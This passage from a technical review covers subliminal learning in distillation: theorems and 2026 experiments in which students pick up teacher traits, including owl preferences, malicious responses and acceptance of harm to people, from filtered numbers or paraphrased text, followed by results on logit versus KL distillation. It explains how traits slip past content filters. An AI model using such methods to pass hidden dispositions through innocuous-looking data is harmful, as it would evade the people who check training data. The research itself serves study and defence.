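When the teacher changes by (1, −1, 0) or (0, 0, 5), the output stays the same and the student learns nothing. When the teacher changes by (2, −1, 0), the inner product is positive, but the student's second weight rises while the teacher's falls. A trait that depended only on that weight would move in the opposite direction from the teacher's. The theorem covers the teacher's change as a whole, so any one trait may be an exception.

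The argument also requires the student and teacher to start from the same weights. A student with different starting weights has its own Jacobian $J'$, and $D^\top J'^\top J D$ can have either sign. Its gradient also includes a term for the disagreement between the two models before the teacher changed. Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) tested this requirement in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, using a digit classifier like the one Cloud and colleagues used. The student learned only to match the teacher's extra, meaningless outputs on images of random noise. It recognised 75.2% of real digits when it shared the teacher's starting weights, but only 9.5%, about chance, when it didn't.

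Starting from the same network as the teacher is not enough if the outputs the student trains on carry too little information about what the teacher learned. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, trained small networks on both digits and pictures of clothing. They then trained a copy of each further so that it confused trousers with sandals, and used it as the teacher. The student started from the original network and was trained only to match the teacher's outputs for digits. With a single hidden layer of four units, the student confused the two items about 41% as often as the teacher did, and in small convolutional networks it almost never did. Zhang and Chen estimated how much of the relevant weight change was visible in the digit outputs, getting about 0.11 for the four-unit network and about zero for the convolutional ones.

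### From one step to thousands

Zhang and Chen describe the theorem as applying only near the starting point. Once the student has moved, its Jacobian is different, and the proof does not guarantee that the next step will point the same way. A large change in the teacher also makes the linear approximation less accurate. In their digit experiments, students at first did better as the teacher's weights moved further from the starting point, and then did worse.

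Language model training departs from the theorem's assumptions in other ways. A student trained on sampled text sees one token at each position instead of the teacher's probabilities, so each gradient is a noisy estimate of the one in the derivation. Most developers also use Adam, an optimiser that rescales each weight's update by the recent size of its gradients, and this can break the guarantee. If Adam tripled the second weight's step for the teacher that changed by (2, −1, 0), the student would move by (0.1, 0.3, 0), and the inner product would be −0.1.

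The theorem does not apply directly when the teacher is the reference model with a system prompt, because the two have the same weights and $D$ is zero. One way to apply it is to treat a vector added to one layer as extra weights, which are zero in the reference model and equal to $v$ in the teacher. This is reasonable to the extent that the prompt acts like a steering vector, and Blank and colleagues found that it largely does. They also compared the gradients from a cat-loving teacher's numbers with those from neutral numbers, and found a small but consistent component along the teacher's vector.

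In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) tested whether such a small component can add up over many steps, using 100 training runs of the digit classifier. At every step they compared the gradient for matching the teacher's extra outputs with the gradient for classifying real digits. The average cosine similarity was only 0.0075, but it was positive on about 78% of steps, and the students reached an average accuracy of 55.3%. When they removed the shared component from each update where the similarity was positive, accuracy fell to 10.1%, although the students matched the extra outputs just as well as before.

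This is good evidence that the weak alignment causes the learning. The intervention was slightly lopsided because it left in place the updates that happened to work against digit recognition, but that seems unlikely to explain such a large fall. To account for the accumulation, Li and colleagues split each update into two parts. One part keeps the never-negative form of the single-step result, and the other comes from other training examples and changes in the Jacobian. They assume the second part is noise that averages out, which may not hold in other networks.

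### Entangled tokens and divergence tokens

The derivation does not identify which tokens in a list of numbers carry the teacher's preference. In 2025, Zur and colleagues proposed an answer they called token entanglement. A language model scores tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens from a final activation with only a few thousand dimensions, so the directions for different tokens must overlap. Suppose the directions are (1, 0) for "owl", (0.8, 0.6) for "087" and (−0.6, 0.8) for "512". Moving the final activation by 1 along the owl direction raises the logit for "owl" by 1 and the logit for "087" by 0.8, and lowers the logit for "512" by 0.6. A teacher that loves owls would then write "087" more often, and a student that learned to do the same would also come to favour owls.

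Schrodi and colleagues replied that token entanglement cannot be the whole explanation. According to Blank and colleagues, Schrodi's team showed that students still acquire the preference when they train only on tokens that are not entangled with it. Schrodi and colleagues found that most of the signal comes from a small share of the data, which they call divergence tokens, where teachers with different preferences would predict different next tokens after the same preceding text.

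Tang and Yen (2026), in *Imprinting*, found that divergence tokens made up about 2% of the ordinary reasoning text written by two versions of one model. Whether a word was a divergence token depended on context. The word "how" was one in 35% of its occurrences in one teacher's answers and in none in the other's. A count of words or numbers could therefore miss the signal entirely. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría found in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) that a simple classifier could barely distinguish a panda-loving teacher's numbers from ordinary ones, scoring 0.53 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

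Divergence tokens show where the signal is, but not why a preference for owls would change a number. The link might be meaningful, like the one between cats and the number 9, or an accident of the weights. In *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, Hadley and Gultepe (2026) tested this by adding random noise to a model's weights and using the same noisy copy as teacher and student. If meaningful associations transmitted the preference, noise should weaken them and reduce the transfer. Instead, the transfer became 1.9 times as strong in Gemma 2B and 1.3 times as strong in Llama 3.1 8B.

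The result favours the explanation that a direction passes through accidental connections. This fits the theorem, since only a student with the same accidental connections as its teacher can use them. Alternatively, noise might make a model's preferences easier to change in general. Testing a student with different noise from its teacher would distinguish the two explanations, because the student would be just as noisy but would not share the teacher's accidental connections.

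### Preference gaps and drift

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, measure the signal in whole responses instead of single tokens. For a prompt $p$ and a response $r$, their preference gap is the log-probability of the response under the biased system prompt minus its average under $K$ neutral ones:

$$G(p, r) = \log P(r \mid s_{\text{biased}}, p) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \log P(r \mid s_k^{\text{neutral}}, p)$$

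For example, if a number sequence has a log-probability of −20.0 under the owl prompt and averages −20.6 under neutral prompts, its gap is 0.6, so it is about 1.8 times as likely under the owl prompt. A single response can have a negative gap, but the average gap over the biased teacher's own responses is never negative, because it equals the average KL divergence between the teacher's distribution and the neutral ones. The average is positive if the prompt changes the distribution of responses at all.

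To track the student, Liu and colleagues arrange log-probabilities in a table with a row for each system prompt and a column for each response. A few dimensions capture most of the table, so a short vector can represent each prompt. The trait direction runs from the average neutral prompt to the biased one, and the student's drift is how far its vector under the default prompt moves along that direction. They write the drift after $T$ updates as

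$$\text{drift}_T = S_T + N_T, \qquad S_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \eta_t\, \gamma_t\, G_t$$

Here $G_t$ is the gap of the example used in update $t$, measured with the student's original model, and $\gamma_t \ge 0$ is how readily the student moves along the trait direction at that point. The residual $N_T$ contains everything else, including noise and the effects of the optimiser. If the signal $S_T$ is larger than $|N_T|$, the drift must be positive. This follows from the definitions, so only experiments can show whether $S_T$ is larger than $|N_T|$ in practice.

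A single response's gap correlates only weakly with the drift after one update on that response. Across 1,000 responses in each of four settings, the correlation was between 0.05 and 0.27. The researchers then sorted the responses by gap into ten groups and trained one student on each group for 200 steps. The correlation between a group's average gap and its student's drift was between 0.77 and 0.85.

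Liu and colleagues conclude that weak signals accumulate. But the comparison overstates the effect of accumulation, because averaging over a group removes variation between individual responses, which would strengthen the correlation even without accumulation. The larger figures also come from only ten students each.

In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues tested the mechanism more directly by adding a penalty to the training loss whenever the student's drift left a narrow range. In one setting, a teacher prompted to behave maliciously wrote number sequences, and Qwen 2.5-7B students trained on them gave malicious responses 29.55% of the time without the penalty and 6.45% with it. Both groups of students predicted the number sequences equally accurately. The penalty also reduced the rate at which Qwen students named owls from 30.7% to 1.7%.

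These results show that preventing drift prevents most of the transfer, but not that the student acquired a direction in its activations, because the coordinate comes entirely from output probabilities. During training, the researchers estimate it from the log-probabilities of a fixed set of answers. Many internal changes could produce the same drift, and the penalty discourages all of them.

### Disagreements about training

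Researchers disagree about whether students of prompted teachers learn a steering vector. Hadley and Gultepe found that students learned a steered teacher's vector, but saw no such match when the teacher had a system prompt. Their attempt to train a single steering vector on a prompted teacher's numbers also failed. The missing match conflicts less with Blank and colleagues' findings than it seems to, because the two groups looked for different vectors. Hadley and Gultepe's came from requests such as "Tell me about cats", and a vector for the topic of cats may differ from one for loving them. The failed training attempt is harder to reconcile with those findings. On the other side, *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reports an average cosine similarity of 0.63 between 30 students' shifts and the directions of their teachers' prompts. The students moved about 26% of the way along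 those directions.

The effect of the optimiser on transmission is also disputed. Blank and colleagues could not transmit a preference with plain gradient descent, although their students learned to predict the numbers about as well as those trained with Adam. They traced the failure to a small fraction of LoRA's weights, whose very large gradients dominated each update. When they froze those weights and trained the rest at a uniform rate, the student acquired the preference. Adam therefore seems to help by preventing a few weights from dominating the updates.

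This result is awkward for the theorem, which covers plain gradient descent but not Adam. Cloud and colleagues found that small digit classifiers learn the trait with either method, even after a single step of plain gradient descent. Blank and colleagues could not reproduce concurrent work in which plain gradient descent also succeeded in language models after the researchers tuned its settings. The theorem guarantees a positive inner product after one step but not the size of the movement, so both sets of results are compatible with it.

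Blank and colleagues also found that LoRA raised the preference in Qwen, Llama and OLMo (an open model from the Allen Institute for AI), but full fine-tuning did not raise it in any of them. Students of steered teachers still acquired the steering vector under full fine-tuning, but more weakly and less consistently. LoRA's low rank may favour a simple, nearly constant shift over many small adjustments. However, transfer does not always require low rank, because it also occurs in the digit classifiers, which adjust all their weights.

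Van der Weijden and colleagues repeated the number experiment on three open models, but they used LoRA and a variant of Adam throughout, so their results do not settle either dispute. The effect was strong in Qwen 2.5-7B, weaker in Gemma 3 4B and almost absent in Ministral 8B. After training on numbers from a teacher that admired Donald Trump, the Qwen student named him as its favourite politician about 78% of the time, against 0.06% for a control student. But when the teachers loved elephants, dogs or tigers, the Qwen students named those animals less often than the control did.

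The researchers also tried other data and found that sequences of chess moves transmitted preferences less well than numbers did. They had expected one-digit numbers to transmit less than three-digit ones, since the teacher has fewer ways to vary them, but the effect grew stronger as the numbers got shorter. This fits poorly with Li and colleagues' prediction that varied, unstructured data expose more of the teacher's change. In Li and colleagues' own test on Qwen, the cat preference reached 90.8% with random numbers, 63.1% with gibberish and 34.3% with answers to medical questions. Gibberish is presumably at least as varied as numbers, so variety alone does not explain that ordering either.

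### Numbers from another model

If incidental features of a model's weights carry the preference, a different model should not be able to use them. Blank and colleagues tested this without training a student. They extracted vectors for four animals and six emotions from Qwen 2.5-7B and OLMo 3 7B, then measured whether steering each model with its own vector helped it predict text written by a teacher with that trait. Steering reliably helped when the text came from the same model. Steering OLMo made it worse at predicting Qwen's numbers and had no effect on its predictions of Qwen's ordinary text. When one version of OLMo predicted text from another, steering helped with both numbers and ordinary text, which suggests that models can differ somewhat and still share the relevant connections.

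Liu and colleagues trained students on number sequences from other models. Teachers based on Qwen, Llama and Gemma each wrote 40,000 sequences, and each student trained on the 10,000 with the largest preference gaps, measured on that student. This selection should favour transfer, because it picks the sequences most strongly associated with the trait in that student. The percentages are how often students named owls.

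| Teacher | Qwen student | Llama student | Gemma student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 10.4% | 1.0% | 2.1% |
| Llama | 1.0% | 6.8% | 1.5% |
| Gemma | 2.1% | 0.8% | 29.3% |

Without any training, Qwen and Llama named owls about 1% of the time, so numbers from other models had almost no effect on them. The result for malicious behaviour was similar. Qwen students gave malicious responses 45.2% of the time after training on numbers from a malicious Qwen teacher, and at most 0.4% of the time when the numbers came from Llama or Gemma.

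In five of the six cross-model pairs, the selected owl sequences had a larger average preference gap for the student than the sequences from its own model did, so the failure was not due to a weak signal at the start. The students also learned to predict the selected sequences almost perfectly. In both Gemma students trained on another model's numbers, the drift towards owls was positive after 500 steps but negative by the end. The preference gap is measured before training, and a student can apparently learn the numbers in a way that stops pushing it towards the trait. In a copy of the teacher's own model, the trait direction stays useful for predicting the teacher's numbers for longer.

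### Why text with meaning can cross

An extension of the derivation suggests when a different model could learn the trait. Let $v_T$ and $v_S$ be the teacher's and the student's own directions for it, and $J_T$ and $J_S$ the Jacobians of their outputs with respect to the activations at the layers concerned. Assume for simplicity that the two models have the same vocabulary. The teacher's direction changes its outputs by about $J_T v_T$. With the squared-error loss, this change pushes the student along $v_S$ in proportion to

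$$(J_S v_S) \cdot (J_T v_T)$$

If the two models are identical, this quantity is the squared length from the original derivation, so it cannot be negative. If the models differ, it is positive only when the two directions affect the outputs in similar ways. For example, a direction for loving cats might change the logits of three tokens as follows (the numbers are invented).

| Token | Teacher | Student from another family | Product |
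|---|---|---|---|
| "purr" | +1.0 | +0.8 | +0.80 |
| "087" | +0.3 | −0.2 | −0.06 |
| "512" | −0.2 | −0.1 | +0.02 |

With all three tokens in the data, the total is 0.76, and the student learns to love cats. If a filter removes "purr", the total is −0.04, and the student does not. A copy of the teacher would still learn from the numbers alone, since its total for them is $0.3^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.13$. The relation between "purr" and cats is similar across model families because they learned from similar human text, in which the word goes with cats, but no such text fixes the relation between cats and 087. Blank and colleagues likewise explain the difference by saying that a steering vector has some effects that would be similar in any model and others specific to one model, and that filtering removes mainly the first kind.

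A 2026 paper by Draganov and colleagues fits this account. Hu and colleagues cite it as evidence that traits can pass between different models when the teacher answers a semantically broad set of questions. In an earlier version of the paper, the teachers answered general-purpose questions. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) reports that associations with the trait remained in the text after filtering, so the students may simply have learned from the text's meaning.

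Natural language can also carry a model's private signal, so a successful transfer through ordinary text doesn't prove that the meaning of the text caused it. Gisler and colleagues asked an animal-loving version of GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, to paraphrase sentences faithfully, and discarded any paraphrase that changed the meaning. Training another copy of the model on paraphrases of unrelated sentences raised its preference for dolphins by 19.1 percentage points. Training on paraphrases of sentences that insulted dolphins still raised it by 18.1 points. The content was neutral or hostile, so the wording must have carried the preference. They tested only copies of one model, so their experiment doesn't show whether wording alone can carry a preference to a different model.

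Tang and Yen provide the clearest case of transfer between model families through useful data. They trained one version of Qwen3-32B to accept a risk of harm to people when this served its goal, and another to avoid that risk. Both versions then answered the same science and mathematics questions, and Tang and Yen kept only the correct answers. They trained each student on one version's answers, then tested it on invented management decisions in which the profitable option might hurt someone. Granite 4.1 8B, an IBM model, avoided the harmful option in 51.5% of cases after learning from the cautious teacher and 28.1% after learning from the other. Qwen 2.5-7B and Ministral 8B also avoided it more often after learning from the cautious teacher.

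In the reproduction by van der Weijden and colleagues, Ministral acquired almost no preferences from its own number sequences. The traits and tests were different, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that Ministral can learn a disposition from reasoning written by a model from another family, even though number sequences hardly affect it.

It is less clear what in a correct answer to a science question conveys an attitude to risk. When Tang and Yen excluded the divergence tokens from the training loss, the difference between the two Granite students fell from 23.5 points to 9.5. Excluding the same number of random positions did not reduce it. For Qwen 2.5-7B, excluding the divergence tokens reduced the difference from 27.7 to 19.6. A difference also remained after other models had rewritten the answers. Rewriting would probably remove a model-specific signal in the choice of tokens,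 but it could preserve a way of reasoning or a habit of emphasis. A divergence token may also influence the sentences after it, which stay in the training data when the token is excluded from the loss.

The effect depended on the teacher. With teachers based on Mistral Small 3.2, the differences were smaller, and the Granite students hardly differed. Tang and Yen measured the students' choices, not their activations, so they established only that behaviour transferred.

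## Why matching outputs does not guarantee matching features

Filtered numbers carry very little information about what a teacher computes. The teacher's full probabilities, over many kinds of input, carry far more, but matching them still may not force a student to learn the teacher's features. A theorem supports the idea that it would, for the final layer of two models with exactly equal outputs. The theorem doesn't apply when the outputs are only close, as a real student's are, or when the student is much narrower than its teacher, as is often the case.

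### What identical outputs determine

Most language models and many image classifiers end in the same way. For an input $x$, the final layer produces an activation $f(x)$ with $m$ entries. Every possible output $y$, such as a token or a class, has its own output vector $g(y)$ of the same length, and the logit for $y$ is the dot product of the two:

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{f(x)\cdot g(y)}}{\sum_{y'} e^{f(x)\cdot g(y')}}$$

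Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, start from a theorem that Roeder and others had proved about such models. Suppose a teacher $(f, g)$ and a student $(f', g')$ have final layers of the same width and give every output the same probability on every input. If the teacher meets a requirement called the diversity condition, some invertible matrix $A$ satisfies

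$$f(x) = A f'(x) \quad \text{for every } x$$

The two final layers are then linearly equivalent. The networks below them can have any architecture.

The diversity condition requires both the activations and the differences between output vectors to span all $m$ dimensions. The differences can do so only if there are more outputs than dimensions. GPT-2 can easily meet the condition because it has about 50,000 tokens and far fewer dimensions. Hinton and colleagues' large digit recogniser cannot, because it had only 10 classes and 1,200 units in each hidden layer.

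The proof is short. The ratio of two probabilities depends only on the difference between their logits, because the denominators cancel. If the models agree on all probabilities, then for any output $y$ and a fixed reference output $y_0$,

$$f(x)\cdot\big(g(y)-g(y_0)\big) = f'(x)\cdot\big(g'(y)-g'(y_0)\big)$$

The diversity condition lets us choose $m$ outputs whose difference vectors in the teacher are linearly independent. If these vectors are the columns of $L$ and the student's corresponding vectors are the columns of $L'$, the $m$ equations become $L^\top f(x) = L'^\top f'(x)$. Since $L$ is invertible, $f(x) = A f'(x)$, where $A = (L^\top)^{-1}L'^\top$.

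In the earlier example, the teacher stores $(a, b)$ and the student stores $(a+b,\ b)$. With the output vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0), the teacher's three logits are $a$, $b$ and 0. The student produces the same logits with the output vectors (1, −1), (0, 1) and (0, 0). Here $A$ subtracts the second entry of the student's activation from the first.

The theorem implies that every direction $v$ in the teacher's final layer has a counterpart $A^{-1}v$ in the student's. Adding $A^{-1}v$ to the student's activation changes the student's probabilities exactly as adding $v$ to the teacher's activation changes the teacher's. A linear probe that works on one model also has an equivalent in the other.

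The two networks that computed the larger of two numbers gave the same outputs but stored different information. They don't contradict the theorem, because each network had two stored values but only one output, so the output could not determine how the network divided the number between the two values.

### A small KL divergence with a different representation

When the outputs are nearly equal rather than equal, the conclusion can fail completely. Suppose a teacher sorts pictures into four animals and has a two-dimensional final layer. Its four output vectors each have length $\rho$, and any two are perpendicular or opposite. The activation for a picture has length 1 and points in the same direction as the output vector for the correct animal. The student is identical except that the directions for fox and rabbit are swapped.

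| Picture | Teacher's activation | Student's activation |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Fox | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) |
| Rabbit | (−1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Horse | (0, −1) | (0, −1) |

Both models give the right animal the same probability and differ only in the probabilities they give the wrong ones. For a picture of a cat, the teacher gives rabbit the lowest probability, while the student gives fox the lowest. With $\rho = 3$, the KL divergence is about 0.13. With $\rho = 10$, both models give the right animal a probability of 99.99%, and the KL divergence is about 0.00045. As $\rho$ grows, the KL divergence approaches zero, but the activations do not change.

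The teacher has a direction for meat-eaters, (1, 1), whose dot product with the activation is 1 for cats and foxes and −1 for rabbits and horses. In the student, cats and foxes lie at opposite points, as do rabbits and horses, so no straight line separates the meat-eaters from the other animals. A linear probe therefore cannot find the concept in the student's final layer, although the student's answers are almost indistinguishable from the teacher's.

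Nielsen and colleagues prove that whenever there are more outputs than dimensions, one can construct two models whose KL divergence is as small as one likes but whose activations are not related by any linear map. Their proof permutes the output vectors and moves the activations with them.

To measure how closely two representations are related, they use the mean canonical correlation. The method finds the direction in each model that gives the strongest correlation between the two models' activations, then the next strongest pair, and so on, and averages the correlations. The average is 1 if a linear map relates the two representations and 0 if they have no linear relation at all. In the animal example it is 0.5, because (1, −1) separates cats and horses from foxes and rabbits in both models, but nothing in the student correlates with the meat-eater direction. The pair of models that Nielsen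 and colleagues simulated is more extreme:

| Length of output vectors | KL divergence | Mean canonical correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8866 | 0.0006 |
| 6 | 0.2230 | 0.0007 |
| 9 | 0.0369 | 0.0004 |
| 12 | 0.0055 | 0.0006 |
| 15 | 0.0008 | 0.0008 |
| 18 | 0.0001 | 0.0010 |

The KL divergence falls by almost four orders of magnitude, and the representations remain unrelated throughout.

This result shows what can happen, but not how often training produces it. The researchers looked for the same pattern in image classifiers with two-dimensional final layers, trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of photographs in ten classes. In one training run, the cluster of trucks lay between automobiles and ships, and in another it lay between automobiles and horses. The mean canonical correlation between the two networks was 0.55. This difference in arrangement resembles the permutation in the proof,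 but the two networks' outputs were not close. Their KL divergence was about 1.13, nearly as large as either network's loss on the true labels (about 1.2).

Other experiments by the same researchers suggest that training often avoids the worst cases. They trained 20 networks at each of five widths, from 16 to 256 units, to classify points in a plane, and kept those with more than 90% accuracy. The wider networks learned more similar representations. Very different solutions are mathematically possible, but large networks may tend towards similar ones for reasons unrelated to the loss.

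### The distance between logits

The animal example suggests that it is better to compare outputs by their logits than by their probabilities. As $\rho$ grows, the probabilities of the wrong animals shrink towards zero in both models, but the two models' logits for those animals move further apart. For a picture of a cat, the teacher's logits for fox and rabbit are 0 and $-\rho$, and the student's are $-\rho$ and 0. The squared distance between these logits is $2\rho^2$, which is 18 when $\rho = 3$ and 200 when $\rho = 10$.

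Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, define the logit distance as the square root of the average squared difference, after shifting each model's logits so that they average zero:

$$d_{\text{logit}}^2 = \text{mean}_x\,\|u(x) - u'(x)\|^2$$

Here $u(x)$ and $u'(x)$ are the two models' lists of logits. They prove that a small logit distance does imply similar final layers:

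$$\text{mean canonical correlation} \ge 1 - \frac{d_{\text{logit}}^2}{m\,\mu_m}$$

The teacher's logits vary along $m$ independent directions, and $\mu_m$ is their variance along the direction in which they vary least. If $m = 10$ and $\mu_m = 4$, a squared logit distance of 8 guarantees a correlation of at least 0.8. If one of the teacher's dimensions has little effect on its outputs, $\mu_m$ is small and the guarantee is weak.

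A similar bound covers individual concepts. If a linear probe reads a concept from the teacher's final layer, some linear probe on the student's final layer reproduces that probe's probabilities with a KL divergence of at most

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\|M\|^2\, d_{\text{logit}}^2$$

where the matrix $M$ expresses the probe's weights as combinations of the teacher's output vectors, and $\|M\|$ is the most by which it can lengthen a vector. A concept that strongly affects the logits needs only small combinations, so the student must keep it. For a concept that barely affects them, $\|M\|$ can be large, and the bound then permits a large loss.

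Even a perfect canonical correlation doesn't establish that a direction has the same effect in both models. Nielsen and colleagues construct a model with five classes, then create a second by rotating the first model's output vectors 45 degrees clockwise and its activations 45 degrees anticlockwise. Both sets of vectors have a perfect canonical correlation with the originals. But because the rotations are in opposite directions, inputs that the first model puts in class 1 go to class 2 in the second. The researchers therefore also use a stricter measure of dissimilarity, which uses the output vectors to construct the map between activations and is zero only when the two models' outputs are identical.

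### How much KL divergence guarantees

The squared logit distance is always at least twice the KL divergence, so a student that matches the logits closely also matches the probabilities. The reverse holds only with a large factor. If neither model ever gives any output a probability below $\tau$, and $\tau$ is less than 1/3, Nielsen and colleagues show that

$$d_{\text{logit}}^2 \le \frac{4(\ln \tau)^2}{\tau}\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}$$

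For a language model with 50,000 tokens, the factor is enormous. The probabilities add up to 1, so the smallest is at most 1/50,000, or 0.00002, and the factor is at least

$$4 \times 10.82^2 \times 50{,}000 \approx 23 \text{ million}$$

With this factor, a KL divergence of 0.01 guarantees only that the squared logit distance is below about 234,000. To guarantee a squared distance below 1, the KL divergence would have to be under about 0.00000004. The guarantee is much weaker for real models, because $\tau$ reaches 0.00002 only if both models assign every token the same probability, in which case their output distributions are identical. If the least likely token has a probability of $10^{-10}$, the factor is about 21 trillion.

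In most cases the KL bound adds no information. Every log-probability lies between $\ln \tau$ and 0, where $\tau$ is the smallest probability, so with $k$ tokens the squared logit distance is at most $k(\ln\tau)^2$ whatever the KL divergence. The KL bound is tighter only when the KL divergence is below $k\tau/4$, which is about one millionth for 50,000 tokens and $\tau = 10^{-10}$.

The bound cannot be improved much, even with a better proof. Nielsen and colleagues consider a case with two outputs, where the first has probability $2\tau$ in one model and $\tau$ in the other. As $\tau$ shrinks, the squared logit distance between the models stays at about 0.24, while the KL divergence is only about $0.39\tau$. The factor multiplying the KL divergence in the bound must therefore grow at least in proportion to $1/\tau$.

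The KL gradient for each student logit is the difference between the two models' probabilities, so training hardly corrects differences on labels that both models give very low probabilities. If the teacher gives a label a probability of one in a million and the student gives it one in a billion, the log-probabilities differ by 6.9, but the gradient is only about one millionth. Under the squared logit loss, the correction depends on the difference between the logits, regardless of how likely the label is.

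Sampled text makes the problem worse, because a token with a probability of one in a million appears only about once in a million draws.

### Distillation with the two losses

Nielsen and colleagues compared the losses on three datasets. Synth consists of points in a plane, arranged in spirals and divided into seven classes. CIFAR-100 contains photographs in 100 classes. SUB contains about 38,000 generated pictures of birds, each showing one of 33 species and one of 33 attributes, such as a particular crest colour. The models' final layers have two dimensions for Synth, 50 for CIFAR-100 and 10 for SUB. The SUB teachers trained on both species and attributes, but the students learned only from the teachers' outputs for species.

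For each dataset, the researchers trained five teachers, and five students per teacher with each loss. The losses were the KL divergence, the squared logit distance, and the sum of the absolute differences between logits.

| Dataset | Student's loss | Correct labels | KL divergence from teacher | Mean canonical correlation | Attributes read by a linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synth | KL | 99.9% | 0.046 | 0.580 | – |
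| Synth | Absolute logit | 99.9% | 0.006 | 0.999 | – |
| Synth | Squared logit | 99.9% | 0.002 | 0.999 | – |
| CIFAR-100 | KL | 48.0% | 1.29 | 0.515 | – |
| CIFAR-100 | Absolute logit | 49.2% | 1.33 | 0.767 | – |
| CIFAR-100 | Squared logit | 49.3% | 1.32 | 0.763 | – |
| SUB | KL | 92.9% | 0.645 | 0.417 | 5.5% |
| SUB | Absolute logit | 92.2% | 0.151 | 0.993 | 74.7% |
| SUB | Squared logit | 91.9% | 0.173 | 0.994 | 72.4% |

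On SUB, the KL students recognised species slightly better than their teachers, which scored 91.5%. But a linear probe on the KL students' final layer identified the attribute only 5.5% of the time, where guessing would give about 3%. The same kind of probe scored 92.3% on the teachers and over 70% on the students trained on logits. The logit-trained students received no attribute labels, so the information reached them through the teacher's logits for the 33 species, including species to which the teacher assigned very low probabilities.

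However, these results do not show that a student can match its teacher's probabilities closely and still lose a concept. The KL students were trained to minimize KL divergence, but on both Synth and SUB they ended with a larger divergence on the test data than the students trained on logits. On SUB it was about four times as large. The KL students matched the teacher's accuracy but not its probabilities, so their missing attributes may partly reflect poor training or overfitting.

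CIFAR-100 is a fairer comparison, because all three losses led to about the same KL divergence. Logit training still raised the canonical correlation there from about 0.52 to 0.77. The researchers' stricter measure of dissimilarity also favoured the logit losses on every dataset, although the main text and the appendix give different values for Synth (49.5 and 6.07 for the KL students). But a KL divergence of 1.3 is not small, and they did not probe for concepts on CIFAR-100. Only their constructed models have nearly identical outputs but lose the linear structure.

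The KL loss in these experiments also has no temperature. Distillation at very high temperatures amounts to matching the logits, so raising the temperature might preserve more of the teacher's final layer. Nielsen and colleagues did not test this.

Matching the logits also has drawbacks. If the teacher's logits for unlikely outputs are mostly noise, training will teach the student that noise. Nielsen and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that the logit loss makes most sense when there is reason to think the teacher's representation is worth preserving. The loss also requires all of the teacher's logits, so developers who have only the teacher's text cannot use it.

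The guarantees cover only the final layer. Nobody has proved a comparable theorem for earlier layers, where researchers found most of the causal directions in language models, such as the one for backtracking in Llama's tenth layer. A concept missing from a SUB student's final layer could still be present in its hidden layer of 1,024 units. The researchers have not tested language models either, although these usually have more outputs than dimensions, as the guarantees require.

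Most of the results also assume that teacher and student have final layers of the same width. Nielsen and colleagues dropped this assumption by training SUB students with final layers of 2 to 10 dimensions. The KL students needed only three dimensions to match the teacher's accuracy on species, and adding more hardly increased the attribute information in their final layers. The students trained on logits needed at least six to match the species accuracy, but their final layers kept more of the attribute information as they grew wider. To recognise both species and attributes, a student needs a loss that favours keeping the attribute information and enough dimensions to store it.

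### When the student is too narrow

For the final layer, the cost of being too narrow follows from linear algebra. If the teacher's logits vary along $m$ independent directions and the student's final layer has only $m'$ dimensions, the student's logits can vary along at most $m'$. Let $\mu_1 \ge \mu_2 \ge \dots \ge \mu_m$ be the variances of the teacher's logits along its directions. However long the student trains,

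$$d_{\text{logit}}^2 \ge \mu_{m'+1} + \dots + \mu_m$$

Superposition does not remove this limit, because overlapping directions do not increase the number of independent ones. But the limit applies to matching all the logits exactly, and superposition might still let a narrow student represent most of the teacher's concepts.

Sarkar and Deka (2026), in *Geometric Limits of Knowledge Distillation*, try to calculate how many of the teacher's features a student has room for. Let $\alpha$ be the sparsity, which is the share of the time that an average feature is inactive. Their preprint, drawing on the theory of compressed sensing (the recovery of sparse signals from few measurements), gives the number of features that each dimension can hold as

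$$g(\alpha) = \frac{1}{(1-\alpha)\,\ln\frac{1}{1-\alpha}}$$

A student of width $d$ then has room for $d \cdot g(\alpha)$ features. Sarkar and Deka assume that the student keeps the most important features and permanently drops the rest, and that the missing features set a minimum on its loss.

To apply the formula, they trained a sparse autoencoder with 32,768 entries on the middle layer of Pythia-410M, a language model with a width of 1,024. They found 28,665 entries that were active often enough to count as features, and on average about 218 of them were active at once. This gives a sparsity of 0.9924 and room for about 27 features per dimension. By this estimate, a layer needs a width of about 1,065 to hold all of them. The calculation is easier to follow in another form, as the number of active features times a logarithm:

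$$218 \times \ln\frac{28{,}665}{218} \approx 218 \times 4.88 \approx 1{,}065$$

A student of width 128 would keep 3,446 features and lose 25,219.

Sarkar and Deka then distilled Pythia-410M into five students with the same 24 layers as the teacher but different widths, using the KL loss at a temperature of 2. They define a feature's importance as its average squared activation and predict the loss by adding up contributions from the features that do not fit.

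| Student's width | Weights | Features it has room for | Predicted loss from missing features | Observed KL loss per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 18 million | 3,446 | 0.0795 | 1.320 |
| 256 | 45 million | 6,892 | 0.0400 | 1.008 |
| 512 | 127 million | 13,784 | 0.0111 | 0.733 |
| 768 | 247 million | 20,676 | 0.0016 | 0.652 |
| 1,024 | 405 million | 27,568 | 0.0001 | 0.586 |

The predicted and observed losses are in different units, so the paper fits a straight line between them. Multiplying the prediction by 8.97 and adding 0.623 accounts for 99.3% of the variation in the observed loss. The paper concludes that the loss has a geometric part, caused by missing features, and a part that is constant across widths.

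### Problems with the capacity estimate

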